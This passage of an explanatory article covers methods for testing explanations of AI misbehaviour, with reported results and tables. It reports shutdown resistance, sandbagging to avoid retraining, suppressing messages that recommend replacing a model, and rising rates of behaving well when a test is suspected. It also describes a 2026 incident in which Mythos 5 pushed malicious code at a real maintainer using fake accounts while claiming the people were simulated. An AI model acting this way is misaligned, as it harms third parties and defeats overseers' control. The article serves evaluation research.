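|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
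| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A single rate can be misleading. Without the check, Fable 5 looks like one of the more resistant models to stopping, but it also ignored nearly all the fake requests, and with the check it always stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped more often for unsigned requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because removing the check also removed the named operator and a reminder about verification.

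Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every refusal. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the tool confirmed the signature, though that is less than 1% of all responses there. Some of those failures may be mistakes. In about 18% of the failures in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, it gave unfinished work as its reason.

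The wording of the request provides a little more evidence on whether agents resist in order to finish their work. If they do, they should resist less when told that the task has been cancelled, because nothing is left to finish. That message produced the fewest failures in all three sets. In the runs without a signature check, however, a message from a human overseer worked best, so the pattern may depend on the set-up.

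### An edit that changes too much

A second case involved sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability. The suspected motive was avoiding retraining. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya rebuilt an earlier sandbagging test. The model read a document stating that any model scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would lose some of its abilities through further training instead of being deployed, and then it took the test. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

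R1's written reasoning suggested a more innocent explanation. The prompt said the test would determine whether the model could be deployed. R1 often combined this with the rule about high scores and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya rewrote the scenario in two ways to remove this misunderstanding. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to its normal error rate, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores.

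That conclusion is probably too strong. Both rewrites deleted the misleading sentence, but they also made the document longer and presented the passage about consequences as something models should ignore or wouldn't normally see. A model that did want to avoid retraining might also pay less attention to a threat presented this way. Atrey and colleagues would call these "fat-hand" edits. Deleting only the misleading sentence would better test the misunderstanding, and removing only the threat would test the desire to avoid retraining.

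Gerson and Aditya give five rules for writing better scenarios, based on more than twenty that they built:

- The behaviour should have several plausible causes.
- It shouldn't follow from a well-known tendency of models, such as honesty.
- The user's wishes should be clear.
- Nothing in the scenario should suggest the bad action and supply a reason for it.
- The situation should be realistic.

They judge that Palisade's scenario follows the first rule well but the third poorly. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on distinguishing malign intent from other causes, such as confusion, likewise starts each investigation by generating hypotheses.

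### Twelve factors at once

Editing one scenario at a time is slow, and the result may hold only for that scenario. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a more systematic method. They wrote 11 environments in which a model could take an unsanctioned action, meaning one that breaks norms or goes against what people intended. In one, a model that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the model. They could vary 12 factors in almost all of the environments. They call a factor strategic if it affects whether the unsanctioned action would serve the model's supposed goals.

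| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A stated goal for the model | Instructions about avoiding misaligned actions |
| A conflict between that goal and people's goals | Instructions to act alone or to consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the action would achieve anything | The date in the scenario |
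| Whether people can read its reasoning | The label for its reasoning section |

Some factors have as many as eight settings, so there are about 7.4 million combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't try them all, and didn't need to. They chose the setting of every factor at random for each run, which meant that each run provided evidence about all 12 factors. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and used logistic regression to estimate each factor's effect:

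P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − c₂(F₂) − ⋯ − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, and b is a baseline for the particular model and environment. Each cᵢ is a number that depends on the setting of factor i, and is positive if that setting makes the action more likely. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

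P / (1 − P) = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + ⋯ + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Changing one factor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If a goal conflict adds 0.69 to the sum, it doubles the odds, because exp(0.69) is about 2. That would raise a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 50% to about 67%.

Equal rises in percentage points can change the odds by very different factors. A four-point rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2 (from 1/99 to 5/95), while a four-point rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only about 1.2 (from 1 to 54/46). In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route multiplied the odds of a shortcut by 11.

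Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds because they want to know how sensitive a model is to a factor. Percentage points may matter more to someone deciding whether to use the model, because both rises add four incidents per hundred runs. The formula also assumes that the factors act independently. If a threat affects a model only when its instructions are unclear, as the shutdown results suggest, the regression would give an average effect that is too small for unclear instructions and too large for clear ones.

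### Findings on strategic and non-strategic factors

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the regression's predictions. If S is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N from the non-strategic factors alone, and T from all 12 together, the strategic share is

(S − N + T) / 2T

For example, if S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the share is 55%. The actual share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

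The four most influential factors were a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions about misaligned actions, and instructions about acting alone. In 92% of the cases where the stated goal or the goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour, as expected. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't choosing actions mainly for their consequences, although the scenarios often conveyed this factor more subtly than threats and conflicts.

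Strategic factors didn't become more or less important in more capable models, but these models reacted more strongly to goal conflicts, especially Claude models from late 2025. Much of that effect came from one environment, where the user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase and the unsanctioned action is not sending it. The Claude models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking may have been a sensible response to a tense situation, so even a large, well-measured effect can have an innocent cause.

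The figure of one half is hard to interpret. In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, the researchers describe the split as somewhat arbitrary, because a different choice of factors might have changed it. Järviniemi and colleagues also call the line between strategic and non-strategic factors a judgement call. They list further limits:

- They designed the environments to bring out unsanctioned behaviour, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.
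- Many of the unsanctioned actions were mild, and models may respond differently when the action is seriously harmful.
- Some models showed signs of recognising the test.
- The method measures which changes affect behaviour, without explaining how a model reaches its decisions.

That last limit also affects the dispute over shutdown. A goal conflict might increase unsanctioned behaviour because the model is pursuing its goal against people's wishes, or because the paragraphs describing the conflict draw its attention to the action. The regression would give the same coefficient in both cases.

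### Searching until something happens

Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour in their first environments, and had to revise them until some appeared. This is common in research on rare behaviour, but it can lead to circular analysis, which Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it.

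Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, and runs each one 50 times. The true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in every version, so each produces one case on average. The chance of no cases in 50 runs is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, and the chances of one and two cases are 37.2% and 18.6%. That leaves a 7.8% chance of three or more cases, an apparent rate of at least 6%. The chance that at least one of the 20 versions shows a rate that high is 1 − 0.922²⁰, or about 80%.

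The researcher keeps that version and writes a control without the threat. Both versions have a true rate of 2%, and the control has a 92% chance of producing two cases or fewer in 50 runs. Because the chosen version's first result was high by chance, the rate seems to fall when the threat is removed, and the researcher concludes that the model was trying to preserve itself.

Running the chosen version again with fresh samples would expose this mistake. In 1,000 new runs, a true rate of 2% would produce about 20 cases, while a true rate of 6% would produce about 60.

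More runs can't correct a second kind of error. If the researcher keeps revising the scenario with the threat in place, the final wording will be one that often produces the behavior when combined with the threat. Removing the threat then really does lower the rate, but removing some other detail that was present throughout the revisions might lower it too. The drop shows that the researcher tuned the scenario to one set of conditions, and it is weak evidence of self-preservation.

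Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each revision on random combinations of the 12 factors and aiming for revisions that raised the average rate. They also picked the models for these trials at random, so that the environments wouldn't suit one model, and published their research questions and planned analysis in advance. These safeguards make comparisons between factors fairer, but they don't make the environments more typical of real use.

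Another useful safeguard is to report how many versions came before the published one. Palisade's researcher said that shutdown resistance appeared in roughly the second set-up they tried, so it is unlikely that they found it only by searching through many set-ups. The researcher accepted that outsiders couldn't have known this and that they had reason to be sceptical.

### The criticism of scheming research

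In AI safety, "scheming" means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises the evidence for scheming. It compares this evidence with that from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they hadn't measured how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted another chimpanzee's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them.

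Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in terms that imply human motives. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another example, researchers studying chess-playing models counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although they could have been bad moves.

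Summerfield and colleagues argue that the story in shutdown experiments makes an ordinary result sound alarming. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might sometimes recommend the first and sometimes the second. They think this conflict has the same form as one between finishing a task and allowing shutdown, yet nobody would call the dessert result a threat to humanity.

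The dessert example suggests a good control, which is to give a model equally strong conflicting instructions about shutdown and about something trivial, then compare how often it favours its original task. If the rates are equal, shutdown itself has no special effect. But continuing the task could still be harmful when an operator needs to stop the agent.

Some researchers defend anecdotes by arguing that a single example can reveal a serious risk. Summerfield and colleagues agree that examples can draw attention to a danger, but argue that repeated measurements are needed to estimate its size. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, but one who does it regularly on important points is probably cheating. Summerfield and colleagues recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurs, adding proper controls, and varying how direct or ambiguous the instructions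 are.

Research has since moved in that direction. Summerfield and colleagues complained that, as far as they could tell, none of the main studies of scheming had passed peer review. In 2026, a journal published Palisade's enlarged study. Järviniemi and colleagues developed their factor design partly in response to the criticism.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that misbehaves only because it follows instructions is much less worrying, since people can tell it what to do. That is true if clear instructions reliably work. In the blocked jobs of *Instrumental Choices*, the policy clearly forbade the shortcut, but agents still took it in 37 of 210 runs.

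## Testing whether the explanation holds in the full setting

The agents that took forbidden shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* worked in invented offices, and an explanation that fits them may be wrong about an agent with a real job. Checking this takes a transfer test, in which a researcher derives a prediction from the simplified environment and tries it in the full setting:

1. Before seeing any results, write down what the explanation predicts in the full setting and what a rival explanation predicts there.
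2. Put the removed features back into the simplified environment one at a time, and run the agent after each.
3. Record where a prediction first fails. Then put back only the feature that seems responsible, to see whether it causes the failure by itself.
4. Run the agent in the full setting, in a situation where the explanation and its rival predict different things.

Suppose the delivery robot, in a bare replica of its warehouse, turns away from a yellow stripe in 19 of 20 runs and goes straight in all 20 runs without the stripe. The proposed explanation is that the robot avoids yellow stripes, but it might instead avoid any bright mark on the floor. Both explanations predict its usual detour in the real warehouse, so watching it work there can't distinguish them. A better test is to lay white tape across an ordinary walkway in the real warehouse. The robot should drive over the tape if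 it avoids only yellow stripes, and turn away if it avoids any bright mark.

The replica also lacks shelves, forklifts and the loading bay's doors. Suppose that, with the stripe still missing, the robot turns away in 1 of 20 runs once the shelves are back, and in 17 of 20 once the doors are back too. The robot probably recognises the bay by its doors as well, which nobody could have discovered in a replica without them. The explanation holds in the replica but is incomplete for the warehouse, where painting out the stripe would hardly change the robot's route.

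The researcher then tries the doors alone, because they might matter only when the shelves are there. Trying every combination would be more thorough, but the number of settings grows quickly. With six removed features, it takes 64 settings, compared with 7 for putting the features back one at a time.

### Measuring agreement

It is better to measure an explanation's accuracy only on the camera images where it and its rival predict different actions, even if there are just a few dozen. Accuracy over all images can be high even when an explanation misses the behavior in question. If the robot turns away at 50 of 1,000 images and goes straight on at the rest, the rule "always go straight on" matches 95% of its actions but doesn't explain why it turns away.

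A more demanding measure compares responses to interventions. For an edit e, such as painting out the stripe, the response is

Δ(e) = P(turning away after e) − P(turning away before e)

In the replica, painting out the stripe lowers the robot's rate from 95% to 0%, so Δ is −95 percentage points. If, with the doors back, the robot turns away in all 20 runs with the stripe and in 17 of 20 without it, Δ is only −15 points. Someone who compared the two settings only with the stripe in place would see rates of 95% and 100% and conclude that the settings agree.

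Errors are informative too, because there is often only one way to get something right but many ways to get it wrong. Suppose an agent and a simplified model of it each answer 75% of cases correctly. They might fail on exactly the same cases, or on entirely different ones, so that only one of them is right in half of all cases. If their failures were unrelated, both would be right in about 56% of cases and both wrong in about 6%. Their average scores match in all three situations, so a matching average is weak evidence that the two work alike.

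### Simplified descriptions that fail on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) applied such measures to simplified versions of networks. They trained a two-layer language model on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. The model had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets. Its accuracy was perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on deeper nesting.

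To find the right bracket, an attention head compares a vector for the current position, called the query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. It attends most to the keys that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified the head in the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most in a sample of 1,000 training strings.
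- They replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones from the same sample.
- They made the head attend only to its single best match, which required no sample.

They then checked how often the original and simplified models made the same prediction, and how far their attention differed. If the original gives position i a share pᵢ of its attention, the simplified model gives it qᵢ, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the difference is

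½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

This is zero when the two attention patterns are identical.

With only four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns, but often differed on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have expected the original to perform poorly on new patterns.

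The third simplification, attending only to the best match, failed in the opposite direction. The simplified model closely matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original.

When the original model made a mistake at a familiar depth, it often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, and the simplified version with eight dimensions did the same. Past the tenth level their mistakes diverged, and at levels 11 and 12 the original often still succeeded where the simplified version failed. The eight dimensions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a level is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar strings.

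Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions matched these models better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for precise tasks such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues that help to predict brackets.

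One possible cause is the sample used to build the simplification. If it contains no deeply nested strings, the simplified model may lose what it needs to handle them. Armstrong and colleagues' later results support this, since their tools transferred between language models much better with text from the task. But a better sample may not be enough, because a method that keeps only the largest variation will discard features that vary little, even if they are essential in unfamiliar situations.

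Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. Friedman and colleagues mention that early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so no experiment with bars and grids could have revealed what these cells do.

These results come from small models, and each experiment simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps. Researchers also disagree about testing explanations by intervention. Makelov et al. (2023) claimed that some interventions that replace part of a network's activations with those from another input can create illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that this definition of an illusion was so broad that it also covered good explanations. They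 attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov et al. had trained and evaluated the method. Whichever side is right, an explanation that passes an intervention test on familiar inputs still needs to be tested on new ones.

### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may be able to tell that its environment is a replica, which a warehouse robot can't do, and this can distort test results in either direction. If the agent thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do something it would avoid if real people could get hurt, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because an agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well.

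In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models could tell a simulation from real work. They started with records of staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) using Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers ran the same tasks again in a simulation where another model played the user and made up the result of every command. The model under test then saw one real and one simulated record, in random order, and had to pick which one was the evaluation.

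Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best model reached only 62%. Accuracy far below 50% would also have shown that a model could detect some difference between the two sets. Since the tasks were the same in both sets, the result is good evidence that the simulated users and commands didn't reveal that it was a test.

The same simulation worked less well for the scenarios the researchers cared about most, in which a model had a chance to sabotage safety research. Models still recognised these as tests, often because the situation was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by an unusual task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind but may have no effect on the second. But if agents met the same tasks in real use, they would be suspicious there too, so the test would still be representative.

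Without being asked about testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of these scenarios, or 36.3% when it could reason first. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. They found no sabotage by any model, which is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have behaved the same way if they hadn't suspected a test.

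Those models date from 2025, and newer ones can be much more likely to suspect a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through simulated hacking exercises and read their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the others in less than 10%. Such statements also occur in real use. OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal work that a model thought it was in a simulation, so the statement alone doesn't prove that an agent has noticed it is in one.

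A model can also recognise things that its reasoning doesn't mention. Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend). When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a researcher who read only the reasoning would have underestimated what the model could work out.

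### Replaying the July 2026 incident

Researchers can also start an explanation from something that happened in the full setting, then reproduce it in a simpler one. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of seven models on a simulated computer network, and had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

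Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unsanctioned behaviour in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst of these, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". This suggests that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, which would be a fairly innocent explanation. If so, better information about the maintainer should have stopped the model. Alternatively, it may have been set on completing the exercise and called the maintainer simulated to justify carrying on. In that case, better information would change what it said about the maintainer but not what it did.

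AISI (2026) introduced its test of these explanations in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. The method relies on a common feature of long tasks. When an agent's history grows too long, its harness replaces the history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues produced a summary of the run up to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They corrected wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications. These covered:

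- whether the agent was on the live internet
- how long the maintainer's account had existed
- whether the maintainer was an authorised target
- whether the project had any real connection to the exercise
- whether the attack could help to solve the exercise
- whether real people would suffer the consequences

The researchers started the agent from each edited summary and either let it continue or asked it about the maintainer. Another model simulated the results of the agent's commands, so nothing in the replays reached the internet. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, and ran 25 replays with each, for a total of 225 per model.

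With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the agent continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When an added section explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

These results are strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding. Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion when asked, but that conclusion had little influence on its actions. It did respond when a new section directly forbade the attack, but that section also repeated that the maintainer was real and told the agent to undo what it had already done.

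The edited summaries also contained the agent's ranked plan for continuing the attack. This plan contradicted the clarifications, and the agent may have given it more weight. A useful further replay would keep the clarifications and delete the plan. If the attacks stopped, that would suggest that the agent had continued them because it was following a plan already under way.

The timing of the answers also supports the rival explanation. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of those replays, evidence for a link in one, and neither in six. Mythos 5's account of the situation seems to have followed its actions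 rather than guided them.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as a sign that the world was synthetic, though it really was 2026. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning led to finished tasks, but they don't have the details of the training they would need to test this.

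The gap between answers and actions wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

### What the replays of other incidents add

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models reached real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It had first explained three of them as mistakes, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. After replaying parts of the runs with edited evidence, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong.

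The replays suggested different explanations for different models:

- Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when the evidence of a real internet was clearer, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the rate of attack fell significantly.
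- An internal research model stopped attacking in the original run once it realised that its target was real. In most replays it carried on.

Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have misjudged, at least in part, what it was allowed to do. For Mythos 5, the evidence again points to reasoning that served the task. The research model's original run made it look more cautious than it usually was.

Anthropic also gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the agent had been during the incident. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the agent's conclusions.

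The starting point of a replay can matter a great deal. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that in Anthropic's October replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks that had begun almost never stopped. AISI's main replays started after Mythos 5 had already approached the maintainer, so they are good evidence about whether facts can stop an attack but weaker evidence about why it started.

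### Whether newer agents behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 new simulated exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the reasoning in the runs where the agent didn't try, to find out why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
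|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

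Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. In an exercise with fewer obstacles, GPT-5.5 might well attack, while Opus 5.5 would still have the same reason not to. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because three quarters of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

Anthropic's newer models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but there is disagreement about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. The newer models wrote about being in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic has some evidence from retraining, where adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept separate from training. That supports training as an explanation for the change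 in reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from training.

A fixed-agent test could help separate the two explanations. The researchers could prepare versions of an exercise that differ only in realism, and use a separate set of runs to confirm that models recognise some versions as tests less often than others. If a newer model attacks more often in the more realistic versions, awareness of the test explains at least part of its good behaviour. If the rate stays near zero even in versions the model doesn't recognise as tests, better training is the more likely explanation.

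Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while acting on real people. GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because its commands really were fabricated, and it nearly always wrote that they were. Its attacks still broke the limits of the exercise, but its 32% attack rate may be weak evidence of how often it would attack on the real internet.

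### Signs that a simplification misleads

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent fails after an edit that makes the task easier for people, as many did in HackAtari. | Make an equally large edit that leaves the suspected cue alone. |
| The simplified and full settings agree on the average score. | Compare actions where the explanation and its rival predict different ones, then compare errors. |
| The explanation fits every run so far, but so does a rival. | Design a run in which the two predict different behaviour. |
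| The effect of an edit shrinks as removed features return. | Put back the last feature alone, then remove it together with the original cue. |
| A simplified description fits the data used to build it. | Test it on new kinds of input, and report each kind separately. |
| A simplified model does better than the original. | Check whether it also reproduces the original's mistakes. |
| A scenario produced the behaviour only after many revisions, which invites circular analysis. | Run it again with fresh samples, and report how many versions came before it. |
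| A tool finds a hidden goal in a stand-in agent that had narrow training. | Try the tool on a control agent trained on the same topic without the goal. |
| The agent's stated reason supports the explanation. | Change the facts behind that reason, and see whether the action changes as well as the answer. |
| The explanation rests on one striking run. | Replay the run many times, from several starting points. |
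| The agent behaves well but often mentions that it may be in a test. | Vary how realistic the scenario is, and compare the simulation with records of real work. |
| The agent behaves badly and says that nothing around it is real. | Add evidence that the people and systems are real, while keeping the replay cut off from them. |
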